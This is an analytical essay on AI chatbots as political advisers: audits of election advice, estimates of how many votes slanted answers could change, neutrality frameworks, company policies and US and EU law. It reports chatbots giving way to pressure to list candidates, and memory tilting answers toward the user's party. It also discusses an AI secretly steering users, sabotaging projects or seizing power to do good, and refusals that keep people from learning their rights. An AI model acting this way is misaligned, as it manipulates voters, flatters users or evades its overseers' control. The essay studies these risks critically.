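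A chatbot that declines to say whom to vote for may still list candidates by their positions when pressed. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a reporter posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion, an independent worried about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulation. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI all declined at first to say whom to vote for. The reporter then claimed to be in a hurry and asked, for instance, for a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. All the chatbots except Gemini supplied lists after two or three prompts.

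NPR's test reveals little about the chatbots' own leanings, because which candidate is furthest left on abortion is mostly a factual matter, and the conservative also got a list that suited him. But a voter in a hurry could take either kind of list into the polling booth.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested whether ChatGPT gives different voters different answers. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, over the four days ending on election day. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side). The models were not told which answers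 had used memory.

With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a little under a tenth of a point on the rating scale. Some changed more. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated as neutral with memory off, and one that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The researchers think the difference comes mostly from what the answers emphasise, since they found no substantial change in sources or tone.

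ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This is far below the 79% in the Yale study, but the requests were different. For example, the Princeton researchers had users in Texas say that the cost of living mattered most to them and ask which Senate candidate to choose. Candidates of both parties promise to lower the cost of living, so this priority does not distinguish between them. Nobody asked a second time, whereas Yale's participants could explain what they wanted in detail and keep talking. Tests that send a single question therefore probably underestimate how often voters get a recommendation.

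The Princeton researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users from November 11 to 14, this time asking ChatGPT whom the user should have voted for. Princeton CITP reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. These picks were equally common with memory on and off, so ChatGPT was not simply telling users what they wanted to hear. The lean towards the user's own party was 0.08 standard deviations, slightly weaker than before, and could have been due to chance.

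The picks ChatGPT made after the midterms couldn't have affected them, but they suggest that its restraint before the vote didn't come from having no preference. It may follow a rule that applies only to upcoming elections, or it may respond differently to questions in the past tense. Its sources also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers about whom to vote for cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, and afterwards none did.

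Both rounds also included a set of identical questions about the news. In each round, ChatGPT's answers to them averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side, a far larger tilt than the one towards the user's own party. This isn't clear evidence of bias, because AI models rated the answers, and an accurate answer about the effects of tariffs may be unflattering to the party that imposed them. But if some of the tilt is bias, both Republican and Democratic users are exposed to it.

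### When several candidates fit the voter

A chatbot's leaning or choice of sources matters more when a voter's views do not settle the choice. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes an example from Miyazaki and Hall's study of Japan's snap election in February 2026. Changing an imaginary voter's position on one policy changed how often the models recommended a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's gender or region changed it by at most 7 points. The models were therefore mostly matching voters to parties by policy, as a careful adviser might.

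However, several left-wing Japanese parties held similar positions on the policies in the study, so policy alone can't explain why the models overwhelmingly recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters. That party publishes a free newspaper that AI models can read, while major national newspapers have tried to block AI companies from using their sites. When Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to sort websites into journalism and public relations, the models often classified the party's site as independent journalism.

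A month after the election, the Communist Party held about 0.9% of the seats in Japan's lower house. The models' advice did not win the party many seats, but it could still have changed some votes, since nobody knows how many left-leaning voters asked a chatbot or followed its advice.

In an American general election, when a voter describes her views in detail, usually only one plausible candidate fits them. A primary or a nonpartisan local race is more like the Japanese case. Mia Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, but Claude could not tell from that goal alone whether she should vote for Karen Bass or Nithya Raman.

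A chatbot's influence also depends on what it can find out about the candidates. When Adam Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, it described several positions taken by the Republican, Shelley Moore Capito. NPR reports that it said less about the Democrat, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because she had published less detail and it avoided assuming that she held standard Democratic positions. That was a reasonable way to avoid error, but it gave Johnson, who says he is on the left on immigration, less information about the candidate who may have agreed with him.

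Chatbots can also change election results by giving voters wrong information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services. NPR reports that in the October data, 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a registration deadline that was too late. Such errors would change the margin if they kept more of one party's supporters from voting than another's. Bode and Groome report that another audit found chatbots consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English, so the errors may fall more heavily on some voters than others.

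### How many votes could change

A simple formula shows how these figures combine in a contest between two candidates:

change in margin = 2 × N × s × o × p × r × d

N is the number of voters, and s is the share who consult a chatbot. Of these, a share o start out opposed to the candidate the chatbot favours. Each of them has a chance p of switching, and a share r of the switches last until election day. The last term, d, is the net direction of the chatbots' influence, which is 1 if every conversation favours the same candidate and 0 if they favour the two candidates equally. The formula multiplies by 2 because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

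Suppose a million people vote and 8% of them, or 80,000, consult a chatbot. Half of these, or 40,000, start out opposed to the candidate it favours. If 4% of them switch, as in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, that is 1,600 people. About a third of the effect in that experiment remained after a month, so about 533 still vote for the chatbot's candidate on election day. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the total change is about 1,070 votes, or 0.11 percentage points. If 40% of voters consult a chatbot, the change is about 5,330 votes, or 0.53 points.

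The 4% could be a share of all the participants or only of those who did not support the AI's candidate at the start. Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that about 1 in 25 American voters moved from not supporting the candidate to supporting that candidate. In AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, one of the researchers, gives the same figure as a share of "respondents". Neither article makes clear which group this is. If it is all the participants, the 4% already accounts for people who supported the candidate from the start, so multiplying by o adjusts for them twice, and removing o doubles both results.

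"Not supporting" a candidate can also mean being undecided. Persuading someone who would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote to the margin, not the two gained when a supporter of the other candidate switches. The formula therefore overstates the effect to the extent that the 1 in 25 were undecided.

The table shows the change in the margin, in votes per million, under different assumptions. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it. The 60–40 split and the lower chance of switching are invented for illustration.

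| Assumption | 8% consult a chatbot | 40% consult a chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting values | 1,067 | 5,333 |
| The 4% refers to all users | 2,133 | 10,667 |
| The whole effect lasts until the vote | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Conversations split 60–40 between the candidates | 213 | 1,067 |
| 1% of opponents switch instead of 4% | 267 | 1,333 |
| 60–40 split and 1% switch | 53 | 267 |

The starting values are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, mainly because of p and d. Lin and colleagues told their models to argue for one candidate, while most people who ask a chatbot about an election get a much less one-sided answer. Setting d to 1 assumes that every chatbot favours the same candidate in every conversation, which is close to what would happen if one company controlled all the chatbots and used them to campaign. The 40% used for s is also high, because it includes people who only wanted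 to know where to vote.

These figures are not a strict upper limit, however. A voter who consults a chatbot on the morning of the election has little time to forget what she read, so r could be close to 1 for her. She may also have had several slanted conversations during the campaign. Myers and Rosenbluth report that about 1 in 10 voters switched in Canada and Poland, so p may be higher in countries where party loyalties are weaker than in the United States.

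A very small effect can decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. At 53 votes per million, the lowest figure in the table, chatbots would have changed that margin by about 320 votes. But elections that close are extremely rare, and many other small factors, such as the weather, could also decide them.

Larger percentage effects are more plausible in small local races. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a school board election, knowing almost nothing about the candidates. If 8% consult a chatbot, 40% of those ask it whom to choose, and half of that group follow its suggestion, it sways the choice of up to 160 voters. If it always suggests the same candidate and these voters would otherwise have split evenly, 80 of them change their vote. That changes the margin by 160 votes, or 1.6 points, about fifteen times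 the effect in the first calculation. The share who follow the suggestion is invented, but it could well be high among voters who know so little about the candidates.

### Reasons for doubt

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future. He recalls similar fears about Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that claimed it could influence voters by tailoring messages to each of them. Later research largely debunked such claims. Simon expects persuasive AI to face the same difficulties as other political messages: deeply held views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and many things compete for their attention.

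Field experiments on ordinary campaigning support him. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Campaigns did seem to persuade people in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Myers and Rosenbluth report that a brief conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement from recent presidential elections, though four times a very small effect may still be small. Competition for attention is at least less of an obstacle for a chatbot that voters have chosen to consult.

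Many voters also distrust what chatbots tell them about politics. Lebanon24 reports that only about 22% of people in the Carter Center survey trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give neutral information about candidates. Simon expects people to discount what an AI tells them, as they already do with politicians and news media they dislike. This distrust probably reduces the effect but does not remove it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect even on people who had just read that it was biased against their party.

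The effects of rival chatbots may also cancel out. In the Convovo study, OpenAI's model mostly chose Democrats and Grok mostly chose Republicans, so if both slants reached ordinary users, some of the votes changed by one model would offset votes changed by the other. How much cancels depends on how many people use each chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while 24% use Gemini, the next most popular. If a Democratic-leaning chatbot had three times as many conversations about the election as a Republican-leaning one, d would be 0.5, and half the effect would remain.

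A chatbot that agrees with everyone would have even less effect on the margin. If its memory moves Democrats a little towards the Democrat and Republicans a little towards the Republican, hardly anyone switches. The researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that people may become more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". The Princeton results only partly fit this pattern, because ChatGPT's pull towards each user's party was much smaller than the overall tilt of its answers about the news. More confident supporters might also be more likely to vote, which could change the margin, but only if it affected one party's supporters more than the other's. Lebanon24 reports that Republicans and Democrats used AI for the election at similar rates, which makes a large difference less likely.

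Given these doubts, ordinary chatbot answers probably did not change the result of many congressional races in 2026. The doubts are less persuasive for local contests and primaries, where voters have weaker views and may consult only a chatbot.

### Whether anyone has measured votes

No study seems to have measured whether a chatbot's slant changed how people actually voted. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote, and Rand, a co-author, told AFP that "voting intentions aren’t the same as actual votes". The Yale researchers recorded what chatbots recommended but did not establish whether anyone followed the advice. The Princeton researchers measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on readers.

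Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment that came closer to a real voting decision. During the 2024 election, researchers tested an AI voter guide, which drew on nonpartisan information from the website Ballotpedia, in a study of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Compared with other participants, those who used the guide said they chose candidates who better matched their policy views and had a stronger intention to vote. If their actual votes followed the same pattern, the guide would have changed votes in a way most people would welcome. But these were people's own reports, and the researchers had designed the guide to be neutral, so the experiment doesn't show what a slanted chatbot would do.

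Comparing how chatbot users and other people voted would not answer the question either. Pew found that adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older people to use chatbots for election information, and younger Americans vote differently from older ones whether or not they use chatbots. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to get either a chatbot's ordinary answers or balanced versions of them, then ask them after the election how they had voted. Because the ballot is secret, the researchers would have to rely on what people told them.

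Such an experiment would also have to be very large. If the slant in ordinary answers changed a candidate's share of the vote among users by one percentage point, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group, or 78,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance. That is slightly more than took part in the largest persuasion experiment so far. Asking people in advance how they planned to vote would reduce the number needed, because most would vote as planned. Effects on turnout would be easier to measure, because American states keep official records of who voted, though not of whom they voted for.

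## What an AI should say when asked for its political opinion

Nobody has measured how many votes chatbots change, but companies still have to decide how their chatbots should answer political questions. Suppose a user whose state is about to vote on abortion asks, "What do you think the law on abortion should be?" The chatbot could refuse to discuss the subject, present the sides evenly, state a view, match the user's values, or try to persuade her to support the law it judges right.

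### Five answers to one question

A chatbot that refuses to give its opinion is unlikely to sway the user, who can see that it has refused. The major companies already have their chatbots decline when users ask whom to vote for, although a few more prompts often get round this. The argument for refusing is that a company whose product talks with millions of people should stay out of their politics. But a chatbot that avoids the topic of abortion altogether may fail to tell a pregnant woman how late she can legally have one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, warn that refusals can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Refusals can also favour one side, even if each looks cautious on its own, as when a chatbot will write an essay for abortion rights but not one against them.

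Anthropic and OpenAI prefer their chatbots to present the sides evenly, which lets the user learn why people disagree and make up her own mind. This policy goes wrong when a chatbot treats a settled question as open. Some opponents of abortion claim that it causes breast cancer, but large studies have found no such link, so an answer that gave equal space to both claims would mislead the user. Fisher and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought these questions deserved direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave a range of viewpoints 69% of the time.

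People who value candour would want the chatbot to state its political opinion when asked. If the user knows which side it favours, she can take that into account when judging what it tells her. But she may also give the opinion more weight than its reasons deserve, since people tend to rate AI moral advice highly. The chatbot may also have no settled view. It could make one up on the spot, as it does when asked to reveal its object in twenty questions, and tell the next user the opposite.

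Fisher and colleagues call matching the user's values "reflective neutrality", after the way therapists repeat a client's thoughts back to them. It gives users control, and the company doesn't have to pick one bias for everybody. This works well when someone like Mia Taylor asks which candidate suits her goals. The abortion question is different because the user wants to know what the chatbot thinks. If it tells her it supports abortion rights and tells her neighbour it opposes them, it has deceived at least one of the two people.

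There is a serious case for a chatbot that argues for whatever it judges right, though few people openly defend one. In the abortion debate, one side believes that permissive laws allow the killing of innocent children, and the other believes that bans force women through pregnancies they don't want. If an adviser knew which law was just, it would be strange to praise it for keeping quiet. But nobody has shown that a model judges such questions better than its users do, and if it is wrong, it will make the same mistake in every conversation.

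### What the companies ask of their chatbots

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. The user in the example asked for one, so this rule does not settle what Claude should tell her. Anthropic also holds that Claude can keep an opinion to itself and still be honest, but it calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Claude could therefore tell her that it would rather not take a side on abortion and then give the best case for each side. It should not say that the issue is complicated and change the subject.

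Under Anthropic's other guidance, Claude should also prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, stay accurate, and present several perspectives where there is no moral or factual consensus. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. A business that builds on Claude can turn off the balanced perspectives, for instance in an app where students practise debating against a one-sided opponent.

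OpenAI's rules are stricter about motives. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* quotes a passage of OpenAI's Model Spec that forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The passage's examples of steering include selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics, so a flat refusal to discuss abortion would be hard to defend. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover other companies' products that use the same models.

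OpenAI's reason is that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It also has a business reason, since a ChatGPT that campaigned on abortion would offend many customers, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

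Claude and ChatGPT should usually give similar answers to the abortion question if they follow these rules. The companies differ more over what values the model should have. Anthropic wants Claude to have values of its own and be careful about promoting them, while OpenAI wants a model with no cause of its own. Writing these aims down isn't enough to achieve them, since a model can absorb a leaning from its training text that nobody intended.

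Elon Musk says Grok is meant to be "maximally truth-seeking". That is reasonably clear guidance on factual questions, such as how late in pregnancy most abortions take place, but much less clear on whether a fetus has a right to life. If that question has a true answer, perhaps a truth-seeking chatbot should argue for it; if it doesn't, the chatbot should give only the facts. The slogan fits either policy, and it did not prevent Grok from mostly choosing Republicans in the Convovo study.

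The companies' election policies mostly concern what customers do with the models. Anthropic revised its usage policy in September 2025 to allow political writing and policy research while still prohibiting deception and the targeting of voters. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. A campaign that used either company's model to send voters tailored messages about abortion would probably break these rules, but a user who only asks for the model's opinion would not.

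Anthropic has also published a way to measure even-handedness. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for stricter abortion laws and one to argue for looser laws, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, which argues that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. A model that scores well on this test could still favour one side when asked for its own opinion.

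### Why no answer is completely neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, for people as well as for AI. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position. For example, someone who thinks abortion is murder would not consider a chatbot neutral if it recommended allowing abortion up to 15 weeks. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. It is also hard to check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can be sure of the intentions behind it.

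Staying neutral also poses technical problems for an AI. Its training text and the people who rate its answers have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer in a particular conversation.

These arguments show that no chatbot can be perfectly neutral, but that matters less than it might seem. A referee who sometimes makes mistakes is still much fairer than one who has bet on the match. Fisher and colleagues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, agree that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to get closer to full neutrality.

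Within a single answer, a chatbot has four options. It can refuse to give an opinion. It can avoid the question by giving related information, such as the current law on abortion. It can present all the reasonable views, although someone must decide which views are reasonable. Or it can take a side and label its answer as biased.

Three more concern how one system behaves across all its conversations. Under "uniform neutrality", it gives everyone much the same answer. Fisher and colleagues write this as

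M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are different sets of information about the user, such as her state or party. Reflective neutrality does the opposite by adapting to each user, so a company can't fully adopt both. The remaining option is to publish the system's biases and, where possible, explain where they come from. A system that told everybody in the country to support an abortion ban would satisfy uniform neutrality perfectly, so treating users alike is not enough.

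The last approximation concerns all AI models together. If many models lean in different directions, users can compare them or choose one that suits them, much as readers choose between newspapers. Fisher and colleagues formalize this by requiring the variance of the models' answers to exceed some threshold. But variance is a poor measure of balance. If support for abortion rights is scored from −1 to 1, nine models at −1 and one at 1 have a variance of 0.36. Five models at −0.5 and five at 0.5 have a lower variance, 0.25, although the second group is balanced and the first is almost all on one side. The measure should also take account of the average leaning and of how many people use each model.

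### An answer that both sides can accept

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes a way to test whether an answer is neutral, but first rejects two simpler ideas. One is to train a chatbot until its conversations have no effect on people's opinions. Such a chatbot would work to prevent people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding a good argument from them. The other is to require objectivity. But a chatbot can mislead people with only true statements if it leaves out important ones, and the facts alone do not determine which ones are important.

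Stray instead proposes that researchers show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly represents their view as well as the others. People could approve an answer that they disagree with or wouldn't have written themselves. Among answers that all sides approve of at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in terms that all the main participants can accept.

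Here are some invented approval rates for four answers to the abortion question:

| Answer | People who want abortion widely available | People who want it mostly banned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Argues for access | 85% | 15% |
| Argues for a ban | 20% | 80% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 25% | 25% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 62% | 62% |

Stray's rule picks the balanced answer because both sides approve of it equally, and at a much higher rate than they approve of a refusal. A company that looked only at average approval might instead choose an answer that is unfair to the minority. If 70% of its users wanted abortion to be widely available, 64% of all users would approve of the answer that argues for access, compared with 62% for the balanced answer.

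Requiring exactly equal approval can also rule out a better answer. Suppose a better-written answer gets 75% approval from supporters of access and 64% from supporters of a ban. Both groups prefer it to the balanced answer in the table, but a strict reading of Stray's rule would reject it because the percentages differ. A more sensible rule would be to choose the answer with the highest approval from whichever side likes it least. That rule would accept the new answer, since its lower rating of 64% is higher than the balanced answer's 62%.

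It is harder to decide who counts as a side. Many people want abortion to be legal early in pregnancy and restricted later, and an answer that describes only two extremes would leave them out. Stray wants to include groups with major positions but thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five. The choice also depends on the country and the conversation. He would have a chatbot explain flat-earth arguments to a user who believes them, but not defend a flat earth whenever someone asks about geography. Someone could also try to make a fringe position look popular by planting material in the training data.

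People's approval may be unreasonable too. Readers often see bias in even the most careful reporting on bitter disputes, and Stray accepts that the highest approval rate an answer can get equally from each side might sometimes be only 20%. A group could also learn to withhold approval until the answer moved in its direction. If opponents of abortion believed that it was linked to breast cancer, they might reject any answer that correctly denied the link. Stray replies that people who care about accuracy will also reject answers with missing evidence or bad reasoning. That helps, but a company would still need to check the facts separately.

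Stray's justification is that supporters of both sides deserve equal respect as people, whether or not their arguments are equally good. He is happy for an answer to persuade someone if all sides agree that it treated them fairly. His definition of neutrality seems the most practical one available, mainly because a company could test it. The company could also test the effect of stating an opinion by adding, say, "On balance, I would keep abortion legal" to the balanced answer and measuring how far approval fell among opponents of legal abortion.

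### Whether an AI should push for anything

In "AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial" (March 2026, also published by Forethought under a different title), MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI should sometimes do good that nobody has asked it to do. They give the example of a city planner who, while designing a housing development, warns of the area's flood risk and suggests better drainage without being asked. They want AI to have similar drives to benefit people other than the user, even if that makes it slightly less helpful to the user. They expect the benefits to become enormous as AI begins to help run companies and governments.

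They rule out a chatbot campaigning on abortion because they think prosocial drives should be uncontroversial, and many people would see an AI's attempt to expand or restrict abortion access as harmful. One test they suggest is to ask what users would collectively want AI to do in everyone's conversations, not just their own.

Suppose a legislator asks an AI to help draft a ban on abortion, and the AI notices that her wording would also prevent doctors from treating ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. Pointing this out would help women she doesn't want to endanger, and most people on both sides of the abortion debate would want the AI to do it. If the AI went on to argue that she should drop the bill, it would be taking a side. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* similarly recommends that AI raise ethical considerations people have missed without pressuring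 them. According to Wiblin, MacAskill also prefers that AI have prosocial drives rather than promote a particular moral view.

One objection is that companies could present their own values as prosocial. An AI company might have its chatbot steer people against regulation, for instance. MacAskill and Davidson answer that companies should publish any prosocial drives they give an AI and let outsiders verify them. They also worry that an AI that cares about the world might seize power to improve it. They would therefore give it rules and virtues that apply in particular situations instead of a general goal, and rank them below prohibitions on deception and sabotage. One proposed prohibition would bar an AI from influencing a decision without openly saying that it has an opinion and explaining it.

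MacAskill and Davidson concede that prosocial drives would make dangerous behaviour harder to interpret. If an AI secretly sabotaged a project, its makers might not know whether it wanted power or thought the project was harmful. Strict rules against sabotage reduce this problem but do not remove it. They suggest leaving such drives out of the systems AI companies use for their own research, where sabotage would be most dangerous.

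Another objection is that nothing is uncontroversial. Even encouraging compromise on abortion is a political act if one side thinks that compromise means accepting murder. Customers may also prefer an AI that simply does as they ask, in which case a company that adds prosocial drives is imposing its values on them. MacAskill and Davidson admit that where to draw the line needs much more work. But a line does exist, since almost everybody wants a warning about a flood or a fatal drafting error.

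### Honesty and reticence

A chatbot that declines to give its opinion on abortion may still reveal it through what it emphasises. It might describe a woman's lost career in detail and mention the fetus in half a sentence. Anthropic's rules prohibit creating a false impression through selective emphasis, but a model may be unable to detect its own slant. A user who has just seen the chatbot decline to take sides may then trust its summary too much.

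Stating the opinion would alert her to a possible bias, but knowing about a bias only partly protects people from it. In the earlier example, an answer with two extra claims on one side might move a reader by 0.6 points. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. If stating an opinion protected her equally well, it would reduce that shift by about 0.17 points. By this very rough calculation, disclosure would backfire if hearing the opinion itself moved her by more than that.

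A judge usually avoids public comment on abortion if a case about it may come before her, because both parties need to trust her. When she does rule, she publishes her reasons, and the losing party can often appeal. A chatbot has the same reason to withhold its political opinions, because people on both sides need to trust it too. But it never has to issue a ruling, so it lacks her reason for eventually taking a side, and nobody can appeal against what it says in a private conversation.

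A civil servant may be a closer comparison. British civil servants, for example, must serve governments of different parties equally well, so they keep their views on abortion out of their work. They can still tell a minister frankly that a proposed ban would be impossible to enforce. A chatbot could follow the same rule by saying candidly what a law would do without saying whether it is just. But civil servants' sense of what matters may influence which effects they mention, and a minister has other advisers who can correct them, while a voter may have only the chatbot.

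The case for disclosing political opinions looks stronger for teachers than for chatbots. Some teachers share their views so that students can see how a reasonable person defends a controversial position and can argue back. Others stay silent because students may agree with them to get better grades. Chatbots don't grade most of their users, who are generally adults, so that worry is smaller. However, a chatbot gives its opinion to millions of people in separate conversations, while a teacher has perhaps thirty students, who hear one another's objections and will have a different teacher next year.

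These comparisons favour a chatbot keeping its opinions on contested values to itself, provided it is open about doing so. It should not claim to have no leaning if tests have found one. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", on which a company would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issues and their likely sources. With information like this, a chatbot could tell a user that it would rather not take a side on abortion, and that tests have found its answers somewhat favourable to legal access. That is more informative than "I think abortion should be legal", which might only reflect how she phrased the question.

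It is less clear what the chatbot should do if she still insists on an opinion. If tests show that it takes the same side no matter who asks, a short answer with its reasons and the best objection to them seems acceptable. If its answer changes with the user or the wording, it would be more honest to tell her that it has no settled view.

### Why campaigning would destroy trust

An AI that can only talk would have to change people's minds to affect abortion law. So if it were convinced that the law was gravely unjust, it might try to win people over in every relevant conversation. This would undermine the main reason to talk with it.

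Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a study supports or contradicts a claim about abortion. She asks a chatbot that reads studies correctly 80% of the time, and it tells her the study supports the claim. If she knows it is trying to inform her, she should now be 80% confident. But suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is campaigning and would have told her this whatever the study found. Then she should expect it to say this 90% of the time if the study supports the claim and 60% if it doesn't, so she should be only 60% confident. She learns much less, even if the chatbot was being honest.

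If people discovered that a chatbot slanted its summaries of the abortion debate to help a cause, they would have reason to doubt its advice on medicine or taxes as well. Anthropic describes Claude as being in an unusually repeated game, where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in later ones. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the user how it was trying to influence her.

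People learn a lot from open partisans, such as columnists and defence lawyers, and a chatbot that a party clearly labels as its own can be useful in the same way. But readers know a columnist's aim and can easily read another columnist, whereas they can't make the same allowance for an AI that presents itself as a general adviser and decides for itself when to campaign. An AI that gives accurate information and good arguments on request will probably also have more good influence in the long run, because people will have a reason to keep listening.

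### What the law requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and that are truthful when people ask for facts or analysis. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them, so the rule is partly a disclosure requirement.

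The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts, obtain basic documentation from suppliers, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order does not stop a company from selling a partisan chatbot to the public, and a law that did would face serious objections under the First Amendment and Scanlon's principle. Critics point out that the order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is a target of one side in American politics. The order could therefore push companies towards the government's idea of neutrality even in products the government does not buy.

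The European Union's AI Act also applies to private companies, but it targets manipulation rather than political slant. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

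A chatbot that openly told a user it favoured legal abortion and gave its reasons would almost certainly not violate Article 5. One that secretly exploited a user's fears to change her vote might, although it could be difficult to prove that a changed vote was a significant harm. An unintended slant in an ordinary summary is even harder to bring under the ban, because nobody chose a manipulative technique. In both the United States and the European Union, companies therefore still decide most of what their chatbots say when asked for a political opinion.
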